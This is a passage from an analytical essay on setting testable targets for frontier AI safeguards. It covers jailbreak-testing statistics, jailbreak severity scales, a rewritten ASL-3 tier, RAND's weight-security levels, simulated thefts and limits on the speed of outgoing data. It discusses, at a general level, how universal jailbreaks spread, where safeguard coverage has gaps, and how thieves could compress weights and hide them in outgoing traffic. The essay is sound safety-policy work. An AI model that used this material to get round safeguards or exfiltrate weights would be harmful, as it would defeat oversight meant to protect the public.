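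Random sampling is an inefficient way to find gaps. If 1% of traffic is uncovered, 59 randomly chosen exchanges have only a 45% chance of including any of it, and testers need about 300 for a 95% chance. For a gap of 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Sending a forbidden request through every route is much quicker and would have exposed the contractor gap. A single unblocked request is enough to refute a claim of full coverage.

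Some gaps in the safeguards are deliberate. Help Net Security describes three tiers of access through which Anthropic gives vetted security professionals a less restricted model. In benchmark runs where the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts for ordinary users, four of 50 succeeded with the first tier, Defense Access. With the second, Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none and the model completed 34. Anthropic otherwise requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but certain organisations may use the programme without it.

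These exceptions are reasonable, because defenders need the model for work that looks like attacking. But they mean that a model has several sets of safeguards, and an average across all users would describe none of them. A developer should state coverage separately for each safeguard and each group of users. Otherwise it can report 100% coverage by leaving contractors, staff or vetted customers out of the total, or by counting traffic that a classifier logs but doesn't block. Even full coverage provides little protection if the classifier is weak.

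### Why clean results prove so little

The formulas above do not account for differences between attackers or connections between their attempts, most of which make safeguards weaker than the bounds suggest.

Attackers differ in skill. Suppose one attacker in 100 is an expert who needs ten hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the other 99 never succeed. A test with 30 randomly chosen attackers who work for ten hours each would find no jailbreak about 83% of the time. Those 300 hours without a jailbreak would support a claim that the mean time to find one is at least 100 hours, ten times what the expert needs.

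Attackers also learn. If a competent attacker needs 40 hours to understand a defence and then breaks it, 100 people who each give up after ten hours will log 1,000 hours without a successful jailbreak, which gives a lower bound of 333 hours on the mean time to a jailbreak.

When attackers share methods, their hours add up. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours on average, one person who works for ten hours has a 1% chance of finding one. If 100 people each work for ten hours and post what they find, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds a jailbreak, which all of them can then use. Automation adds attempts much faster than people can. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts, and at a success rate of 1 in 1,000, that many prompts would yield several hundred successes.

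Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates that aircraft software needs. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that American aviation rules require less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim to meet that limit would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

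Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and testing can't establish that at such low rates. A developer that multiplies the miss rates of its refusal training, classifiers and monitoring to get a tiny combined rate is taking the same shortcut.

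*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure should put the chance of another T hours without one at only about 50%. On that reasoning, after 1,000 hours of red-teaming without a successful jailbreak, the chance that the next 1,000 hours will also produce none is only about 50%.

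This does not rule out the targets discussed here. An ordinary test can support a limit of 1 in 20 or a mean effort of 100 hours, at least for attackers who resemble the testers, but not a limit of one in a billion. Attackers also change their methods in response to a defence, a problem aircraft engineers largely avoid because the weather doesn't adapt to their designs.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests applying the precautionary principle at the higher safety levels until better methods exist. Developers would then have to prove that a model is safe. This is a sensible default, but they would still need to know how much evidence counts as proof.

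Refutation is easier because a universal jailbreak can be reused once someone has found it. If an attacker can show a prompt that gets the model to answer 55 of 60 fresh questions, a claim that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time is false for everyone who has that prompt, even if thousands of earlier attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

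Finding one universal jailbreak doesn't refute every robustness claim. A single discovery after 900 hours is consistent with a claimed mean of 500 hours. The developer has to say beforehand whether it is claiming that nobody will find a universal jailbreak or that finding one takes a certain amount of work.

### How universal is universal?

All these tests need a rule for what counts as universal, and any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. FAR.AI's rule counts an attack as universal if it works on at least 54 of 72 questions, so an attack that works on 53 doesn't qualify, though an attacker would hardly notice the difference. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a graded alternative, a severity score from 0 to 10. But the bug bounty it serves still has a pass mark, accepting only answers that score at least 70% on its checks.

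The June 2026 export controls showed why severity grades matter. The government had already acted when Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5, and called the bypass minor. The two sides had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was.

Shortly after the model's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

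- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets, tasks and types of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

Scorers add up the four scores and convert the total into a band from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times as serious as the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples of the two extremes. A public prompt that disables the safeguards across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

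A scorer may use judgement to raise the calculated band but not to lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak could be combined with another open flaw. This is a good rule for refutability because it prevents a developer from arguing down an embarrassing result.

But the developer can still argue about the scores that go into the sum, especially capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad it is. Capability gain also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have helped attackers a great deal. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner can find the flaw.

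That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it is awkward for judging whether a safeguard works, because a developer's result can improve when a rival's safeguards are weak. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $24, as FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, jailbreaking a well-guarded model adds less capability. Discoverability causes a similar problem, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero on that axis but refutes a claim of robustness as well as a public one does.

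A developer could still build a target on the scale, for example that no jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above will stay open for more than 48 hours. The target would be refutable only if it fixed the date of the tools used for comparison and had someone other than the developer do the scoring. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues for outside scoring by comparison with CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, saying that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble earning trust. It also argues that severity scores leave out context, since the same jailbreak does much less harm in a customer-service chatbot than in a model with access to critical systems.

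The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. It scores four components from 0 to 3 and is open for comment until 21 December, with a warning not to rely on it before then. A jailbreak gets the top score for scope if it works, without being redesigned, in at least two unrelated categories of cyber operation. That is a far lower threshold than 75% of 72 questions, so "universal" could mean different things in two targets that otherwise looked alike. Both severity scales cover only cyberattacks, so a target for biological weapons needs its own definition.

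### One tier, rewritten

This example fills in every blank in a tier like Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 deployment standard, for an invented model that could help novices make known biological weapons. The numbers are also invented, and whether they are strict enough depends on how much harm a failure could do.

The claim covers 1 March to 31 August 2027. Each attacking team has three people with jailbreaking experience, ordinary customer accounts, $10,000 and any software they like. An answer is usable if it earns at least half the unguarded model's score. A jailbreak is universal if, with only the question changed, it gets usable answers to at least 30 of 40 questions that the team has not seen before. Each test below is designed for 95% confidence.

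| Claim | Test | Result that supports it | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With 20 attempts per question, attackers get usable answers to fewer than 5% of questions | 181 questions | 4 or fewer answered | 15 or more answered |
| Teams need at least 100 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak | Four teams, 120 hours each | None or one found | 10 or more found |
| Classifiers miss fewer than 2% of harmful exchanges | 1,000 exchanges | 12 or fewer missed | 29 or more missed |
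| At the same cutoff, they block fewer than 0.5% of harmless biology questions | 10,000 questions | 38 or fewer blocked | 63 or more blocked |
| The developer repairs at least 80% of jailbreaks within 72 hours of first use | 14 planted jailbreaks | All 14 repaired in time | 6 or more repaired late |

Two further claims can be tested without statistics. The first is that a universal jailbreak will be publicly available on no more than nine of the 184 days, so a tenth day would refute it. The second is that the classifiers will run on every route to the model, except those used by a named list of staff, with no gap longer than an hour. Testers check this by sending a forbidden request through every route every half hour. A longer gap or a route that the developer forgot to list would refute the claim.

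An outside laboratory that the developer did not choose holds the questions and runs the tests. It registers the rules in advance, has two biologists check every apparent success, and publishes all the counts. Teams that find a universal jailbreak keep looking for a different one until their time is up. The laboratory can use narrow jailbreaks for the repair test, since it may not have 14 universal ones. It runs the first four tests before release, and all five halfway through the period with attack techniques that have appeared since.

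In the effort test, refuting the claim takes ten universal jailbreaks in 480 hours, because fewer could be bad luck. A safeguard with a true mean of 300 hours would have only about a 52% chance of passing, while one with a mean of 1,000 hours would pass about 92% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a developer that wanted to claim 100 hours would therefore need a safeguard with a much higher mean, or would have to pay for a longer test.

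An inconclusive result must therefore also have a consequence. If any result before release does not support its claim, the developer may not say that the model meets the tier or offer it to the public. After release, an inconclusive result requires a new test within 30 days.

If a result refutes the claim, the developer publicly withdraws its claim to the tier within 24 hours and sends all biology questions to a less capable model. The laboratory then repeats the failed test, because a safeguard exactly at every limit could have up to a 23% chance of failing at least one of the five statistical tests by bad luck. If the second result does not support the claim within 30 days, the developer withdraws the model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* goes further and would pause development until the controls reach their required level.

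The claim expires on 31 August even if nothing has gone wrong, or earlier if the developer replaces the model or changes the classifiers' cutoff. The developer then has to pass the tests again with new questions to keep offering the model.

In the earlier example, a hobbyist posts a universal jailbreak and the developer patches it two days later. The 2025 wording let the developer argue that this broke no promise. Under the rewritten tier, the developer patched the jailbreak in time, but it used up about two of the nine days allowed. The effort claim is not yet refuted, because nobody knows how long the hobbyist worked or how many others tried and failed. If four more universal jailbreaks appear by August and each stays open for two days, the developer's claim to meet the tier is false.

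## Can protection against non-state attackers be given a number?

Every claim in the rewritten tier concerns attackers who ask the model for help through the developer's own service. None of these claims holds against a thief who copies the weights, so the developer also needs a target for its security safeguards. Describing the thief in numbers is fairly easy, and RAND, an American research organisation, has already done it. It is much harder to set a number for how often the defence must hold.

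### Attackers with budgets

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then sorted attacks into five classes by the size of the operation and defined a security level for each. The table combines RAND's definitions of the levels with the limits for each class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints those limits in full.

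| Class | Largest operation in the class | What the attackers start with | What a system at the matching level does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 "can likely thwart" amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 "can likely thwart most" professional opportunistic efforts |
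| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, significant access | SL3 "can likely thwart" cybercrime syndicates or insider threats |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state | SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading institutions |
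| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the top institutions |

These limits make a phrase like "non-state attackers" much more precise. A lone professional with $10,000 and a crime syndicate with $1 million are both non-state attackers, but a system that stops the first may do little against the second. RAND treats labels such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as examples and says the definitions take precedence. A criminal group that spent $5 million on one theft would therefore exceed OC3, even without government backing.

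The budgets are less informative about states because, as RAND points out, a spy agency can reuse tools it has already paid for. For example, an agency that has spent $500,000 to find or buy a flaw in a web browser can use it on another target for very little.

### What "likely" leaves open

RAND gave figures for the attackers but not for how reliably a system must stop them. If "likely" in the definition of SL3 means more than half the time, a system could lose its weights in four out of ten attacks by well-funded criminals and still meet the definition. The definitions of SL2, SL4 and SL5 also contain the word "most", which allows for some operations that the system isn't expected to stop.

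The missing probability matters more when attacks are repeated. According to RAND, the most capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year across all their targets. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of stopping each such operation, which seems high enough to count as "likely". If seven independent operations target it, there is a 52% chance that at least one succeeds.

The wording for SL5 is weaker still. A system meets it if someone could plausibly claim that it stops most top-priority operations. A successful theft would not show that the system had fallen short, because the claim might have been plausible before the theft.

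RAND asked its experts for something close to probabilities. For each class of attacker, they rated 38 attack methods, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). Each rating represented how likely it was that a single operation could carry out the method successfully. But RAND did not tie the points on the scale to percentages, and it describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. For most methods, the experts also had to assume the target was an ordinary technology company with only basic defences. The scores are therefore useful for deciding which defences to build, but they don't show how often a company that has built them would still have its weights stolen.

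RAND also lists the minimum measures a system would need at each level, and these include a few numbers. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each of eight layers, and the layers really were independent, the chance of getting through all eight would be 0.4%. If one stolen administrator account opened all eight, the chance would be 50%. Wrongly assuming independence is the mistake that Butler and Finelli warned about in aircraft software. RAND adds another way to make it, which is to overlook a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine, where a thief could avoid all the layers.

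A company can therefore use "SL3" to mean either that it has installed the measures on RAND's list or that its system would probably stop an OC3 attacker. An auditor can check whether the measures are installed by going through the list. But RAND warns that its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so installing the measures doesn't establish that the system would probably stop the attacker.

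### Later work on SL4 and SL5

RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 differed widely, with some thinking the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker and others thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes that the American government spend two to three years developing the missing technology. It would start with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them, then build full-scale secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical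 intrusion and deception, and would sometimes start with an insider's credentials. Nevo sets no pass mark for these exercises, but they are the part of his plan most likely to produce a number.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the RAND levels from weights to the techniques used to build models. Drawing on a workshop with twenty experts, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calculated "gap scores", which compare how capable the experts thought an attacker was with how strong they thought the defences were. They used the scores to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This uses expert judgement more systematically, but the scores still measure opinion. They also found that techniques are harder to protect than weights, because an engineer can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation.

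*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into a standard specifically for AI data centres. It describes SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious operations. This improves on RAND's definition by dropping the words "be claimed to", so the new wording is about what the system does rather than what someone could say about it. But it still doesn't state how many operations the system may fail to stop.

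### How developers word their security tiers

Anthropic's 2025 policy gives the most detail about attackers. Its ASL-3 Security Standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. Version 2.2 lists those attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully help the excluded attackers do harm.

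The table compares this standard with those of three other developers. The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI rely on Nevo's reading of version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's.

| Developer | Attackers named | Strength required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Most non-state groups, some employees, untargeted state programmes | "Highly protected" against most attempts |
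| Google DeepMind | Professional opportunists, for models that substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties | RAND's SL2, so "can likely thwart most" |
| OpenAI | None tied to a concrete benchmark, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely | No concrete measures or benchmarks |
| xAI (June 2026) | Sophisticated non-state actors, insiders, state-sponsored actors and "other foreseeable actors" | Mitigations "designed to protect against" them |

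xAI has the longest list of attackers and promises the least about them. It says that its mitigations are designed with all of these attackers in mind, which would remain true if every one of them succeeded. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, an American standard for protecting sensitive government information, and RAND includes that standard in its list for SL3. But the list has dozens of other entries, and xAI does not claim to have reached SL3.

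Google DeepMind's tier is the easiest to compare with other developers' because it uses a public scale. This may be why Stelling and colleagues scored the company far above every other developer for numeric security targets. The public scale also makes a weak target easy to criticise. Nevo could immediately object that SL2 does not cover crime syndicates or insiders, whereas a critic of "highly protected" first has to work out what the phrase means.

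The one percentage in Anthropic's standard is the 5–10% of employees the company expected to need in security or "security-adjacent" jobs. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had 5.2%. This number measures process, and it depends on how jobs are classified. In a company of 1,000 people, 5.2% is 52 jobs, and reclassifying three of them would bring the share below 5%. The share also doesn't measure how well those people do their work.

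### The footnote of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The new version changed a footnote about which employees the security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but it now excluded all "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

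The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic defined it by access rather than skill. An insider counts as sophisticated if they have continuing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A newly hired engineer who can request an hour on such a system is therefore sophisticated, while a highly skilled hacker in the accounts department who can't request access is a "basic" insider, whom the standard still covers.

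Anthropic presented the limit as one stage in a longer process. It promised "robust controls" against basic insiders and said it would keep improving its protections as it prepared for higher levels. This order is reasonable because keeping people away from the weights is much easier than preventing theft by those who need to work with them. Anthropic had also introduced some protection against the people the limit excluded. Employees needed a physical security key, a stated reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, and their permission expired automatically. These controls would have made theft considerably harder for a lone engineer with a grudge.

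Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, but nobody outside the company can rule this out. Anthropic excluded hostile states because the model would not help them much, but that reason doesn't apply to a disgruntled engineer who leaks the weights to everyone, including terrorists whom the model would help.

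How much the change mattered depends on how many people could request access, which Anthropic's policy does not specify. In a company of 1,000 employees, the standard still covered 98% of staff if 20 could request access, but only half if 500 could. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this number, and some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless a company cut it to the low tens. RAND's SL3 explicitly covers insiders and gives a senior member of the research team as an example. Anthropic's summary of its policy still described the standard as protection against "non-state attackers", although an engineer acting alone is also a non-state attacker.

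A numeric target might not have made the change any easier to see. Suppose the standard had required that fewer than 10% of simulated thefts succeed. Anthropic could have changed the footnote about insiders and kept the 10% figure. It would then have promised less protection under the same number, which could mislead readers more than the word "highly" did.

A number describing which attackers were covered would have helped much more. If Anthropic had promised to stop simulated thefts by any employee, and had published the share of staff this covered, the amendment would have required it to replace "100%" with a lower figure. If it had promised ten tests, five of them starting from the account of an engineer who could request access, it would have had to delete those five. Either change would have been hard to miss, even for readers who skipped the footnotes.

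### Simulated thefts

The most direct test of security is to hire teams to steal the weights. To avoid risking the real weights, a developer can plant a dummy file of the same size and count how many teams copy it out. RAND's attacker classes can be used to set each team's resources, which for SL3 would be ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million.

At that price, testers can't run thousands of attempts, as they can with jailbreaks. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such operations succeed, they would need 29 independent attempts in a row to fail, which would cost up to $29 million. Nevo's quarterly exercises would take more than seven years to reach that number. For SL4, the same 29 exercises would cost up to $290 million and take 2,900 person-years of work.

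RAND's own wording is feasible to test if "likely" means only that a system stops more than half of the operations. If five attacking teams in a row failed, that would support the claim with 95% confidence, at a cost of up to $5 million for SL3. But five exercises can refute the claim only if all five teams succeed, and one to four successes would be inconclusive. Four failed attacks, a full year of Nevo's programme, would not rule out an attacker success rate as high as 53%.

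Protection against insiders needs separate tests. If two of the five teams started with an engineer's account and both failed, insiders might still succeed up to 78% of the time. These exercises should cost less because insiders rely on access rather than money, so a developer could afford to run more of them.

Even a long series of tests would leave gaps. The developer will repair whatever weakness each team finds, so no two teams attack quite the same system. Testers also have to obey the law, so a company can simulate only some of the attack methods on RAND's list, which includes bribery, extortion, placing spies among job applicants and armed break-ins. Nevo notes that commercial testers cannot reproduce certain techniques that states use, so he wants intelligence agencies to do the testing.

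Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had run exercises of this general kind and would continue to hire outside experts to simulate attacks. It did not say how much the teams could spend, what access they started with or whether any of them reached the weights. Publishing those facts would require no new research. A developer could wait to publish until it had fixed the weaknesses, and it could report, for example, that two of six teams had succeeded, without explaining how.

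### The race between copying and detection

Model weights are large, so a thief needs time to copy them. RAND put the size of 2024 frontier models in the terabytes. Copying time is the file size divided by the speed at which data can leave, so limiting that speed gives defenders time to react.

| Permitted speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
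| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months | 7 weeks |

The last column matters because a thief can compress the weights. Storing each weight less precisely can shrink a model to about a quarter of its size with some loss of quality, so a developer should base its target on the compressed size.

A long copying time protects the weights only if the developer catches the thief before the copying finishes. Suppose exercises show that the developer detects and cuts off nearly all intruders within 24 hours of the first data leaving. To keep them from copying all 0.5 terabytes of weights in that time, it would have to hold the total outgoing speed below 46 megabits per second. A developer that cut off intruders within an hour could allow 24 times that speed.

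Testers can measure the detection time by simulating thefts, because they know when they broke in. They can't measure it from records of real intrusions, which leave out the cases nobody noticed, as records of repaired jailbreaks do. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before anyone finds them. A target should also cover the slowest detections rather than the average, since a single unnoticed team can steal the weights. Testers should sometimes copy slowly, because a thief who takes one megabit per second is harder to notice than one who uses the whole allowance.

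Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits on the speed of outgoing data in 2025 and called them a more experimental control than the others it adopted. It hopes eventually to make them tight enough that even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It did not say what speed it allows. A company might reasonably keep the speed secret, since a thief who knows it can plan around it, but it could publish the shortest copying time it guarantees or show both figures to an auditor.

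RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate use. Setting a limit is difficult partly because a popular model also sends out a lot of data. If a service produced a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, its answers alone would take up 32 megabits per second. An intruder who could hide stolen weights in that traffic could remove 0.5 terabytes in less than two days.

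The copying time is the easiest of the security numbers to test, because an engineer can send dummy data through every exit and measure how fast it leaves. It is also easy to misuse. The limit has to apply to the total across all exits, because a thief can use several at once, and it doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive. It also doesn't stop people from imitating a model by training another model on its answers. xAI says it has separate measures against that threat.

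### A yearly probability of theft

A policymaker would probably most like to know the chance that someone steals the weights in a given year, but no test can measure it. Simulated thefts can estimate how often an attack of a certain size succeeds, but the yearly chance also depends on how many such attacks take place, which nobody outside the attackers' organisations knows. If each attack has a 10% chance of success, two attacks a year give a 19% chance of losing the weights, and ten give 65%.

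The historical record doesn't help much either. If a company has gone five years without a theft, the 95% upper bound on its yearly probability of theft is 45%. That assumes it would have noticed any theft; if victims discover only half of them, the bound rises to 90%. Pooling ten similar companies over five years would lower the bound to 6%, or 12% if half the thefts go unnoticed, but the companies have different defences and attract different attackers. The record also includes at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, according to RAND.

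That leaves expert judgement. Experts can estimate a probability, and writing it down with reasons is better than leaving it unstated. But experts whose views range from "SL3 is enough against anyone" to "nothing is enough against the best" would put the probability of theft by a determined state anywhere from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. They agreed much more about which attacks are feasible for OC1 to OC3, so their estimates for theft by criminals deserve more trust than their estimates for theft by a major power. An outsider could not refute either kind of estimate within a few years.

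### Safes, fingerprints and factories

Safe makers have long rated their products against human attackers. Under UL 687, the American standard for burglary-resistant safes, testers attack a safe with a listed set of tools, and the rating gives the number of minutes it must resist them. A TL-30 safe must resist for 30 minutes, counting only the time testers spend working on it.

A safe's rating is useful even though someone could eventually open the safe, because the owner only needs it to hold until guards arrive. A 30-minute safe is a sensible purchase if guards take ten minutes. A limit on outgoing data similarly slows the copying of model weights, so the copying time is the closest thing weights have to a safe rating.

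The comparison with safes fails in other ways. Every safe of a given model has the same steel in the same places, while a company's network changes each time somebody installs new software. Drills improve slowly, but a previously unknown software flaw can reduce months of work to minutes once someone finds it, and a rating based on last year's tools would not account for this. A burglar leaves a hole and an empty safe, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the theft may go unnoticed.

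Biometric standards, which cover systems such as fingerprint readers, set separate maximum rates for accepting the wrong person and for accepting a forgery. The two rates can differ enormously. For example, a hypothetical reader might accept one stranger's finger in 100,000 but one silicone copy in five. A single average would mostly reflect whichever test the maker ran more often. AI developers should likewise report results separately for opportunists, organised criminals and insiders.

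Testers can press thousands of fingers against a sensor in a few days, so they can show much lower failure rates for the sensor than for defences against a $1 million break-in. Some parts of a developer's security can also be tested hundreds or thousands of times. An auditor could send 3,000 simulated phishing emails, or request access to the weights 300 times without the required second approval. Each result would describe only one defence, and a forgery test covers only the kinds of forgery the testers thought to make.

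The IEC 62443 standards protect the control systems of factories, power stations and similar sites, and RAND cites them as an example of a framework designed to be concrete rather than flexible. Their security levels resemble RAND's more than safe ratings do, because each level describes an attacker in words, by means, resources, skills and motivation. The highest is for sophisticated attackers with extensive resources and high motivation. An early text in the series described this approach as a starting point, to be replaced by a quantitative one once better data on threats and incidents became available, but the levels are still qualitative.

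Industrial sites far outnumber frontier AI developers, so if their operators have not collected enough data to turn security levels into probabilities, a handful of AI companies are unlikely to do it by counting thefts. Developers can get more promising numbers by running tests that measure how many funded teams reach the dummy file, how long the teams go unnoticed, and how long they take to get the file out.

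## How could a target be derived from a tolerable level of harm?

The limits in the rewritten tier, such as 5% of questions and 100 hours of work, were invented. To justify real ones, a developer would have to decide how much harm is tolerable and calculate from that how often its safeguards may fail. Aviation and nuclear regulators made similar calculations decades ago, and both had to fill gaps in their data with assumptions.

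### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The European aviation regulator, EASA, explains one such derivation in AMC 25.1309, its guidance on aircraft systems. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. Failures in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so system failures could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours.

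Engineers could check a design against that total only after analysing every system on the aircraft together. Regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 *failure conditions* that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls. They divided the allowance of one in ten million equally among these conditions, giving each one in a billion.

The accident rate and the 10% share came from experience, but EASA calls the assumption of 100 conditions arbitrary. With 1,000 conditions, the limit would have been one in ten billion. The limit is still useful because every manufacturer faces the same one and accident records show whether the overall rate stays tolerable.

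To certify an aircraft, the manufacturer lists the ways its systems could fail and classifies each by its consequences. The regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which the guidance defines as about one in a billion per flight hour. A "hazardous" failure may happen at most once in ten million hours, and a "major" one once in 100,000. Engineers then combine the known failure rates of individual parts to estimate how often each system failure will occur. Even with a low enough estimate, a design isn't acceptable if a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

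The calculation can still go wrong if the severity of a failure is misclassified. Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS, a flight-control function on the 737 MAX, as "major" in normal flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died. Deriving a target for AI safeguards would depend even more on assumptions about people, some of whom would be trying to defeat the safeguards.

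### How nuclear regulators used background risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from the risks that people already face. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. It set a similar 0.1% limit for cancer deaths. Americans had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit for reactor accidents was 1 in 2 million a year.

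Nobody can measure a risk that small by counting deaths around one plant. NRC staff therefore worked back to events inside the plant, with two subsidiary limits:

- damage to the reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation
- a large release of radioactive material, too early for people nearby to evacuate, no more than once in 100,000 years

In NUREG-1860 (2007), NRC staff showed how the second limit connects to the original goal. They estimated that a large early release would give a person living close to the plant about a 3% chance of dying from it soon afterwards. Multiplying the limit of 1 in 100,000 by 3% gives about 1 in 3.3 million, which is within the goal's allowance of 1 in 2 million.

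These estimates require a lot of data. Analysts draw *event trees*, which follow what could happen after something goes wrong, and *fault trees*, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. They fill in the branches with failure rates for pumps and valves, estimates of operator error, and models of weather and evacuation.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies numeric thresholds for core damage frequency mainly when an operator wants to change its licence. The NRC treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small, and it normally won't consider an increase of more than 1 in 100,000. The decision also depends on safety margins and on whether several independent barriers remain. The NRC doesn't shut a plant down just because its calculated core damage frequency exceeds 1 in 10,000 per year.

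Experience offers a rough check on the estimates. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five reactor cores in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were outside the NRC's authority, so this rate doesn't refute its estimates for American plants, but it is a reason to doubt any calculation that puts the risk far lower. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted catastrophes against which to check estimates of their likelihood.

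The NRC also left deliberate attacks out of its safety goals, explaining in 1986 that it had no basis for measuring the risk from sabotage. It said only that this risk should remain at its present, "very low" level. Instead of setting a numeric goal, it describes the armed force that a plant must be able to repel and tests plants with mock assaults. The NRC had far better data than any AI developer, but still declined to put a number on the kind of risk that AI safeguards are meant to reduce.

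### Where engineers stop calculating

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers equipment such as the automatic shutdown system of a chemical plant. Engineers compare how often a dangerous event would happen without the system to how often it can be tolerated. Suppose a tank would overflow once every ten years without a shutdown system, and the operator can tolerate one overflow every 20,000 years. The system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

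The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that operate only occasionally, the levels are:

| Level | How often the system may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
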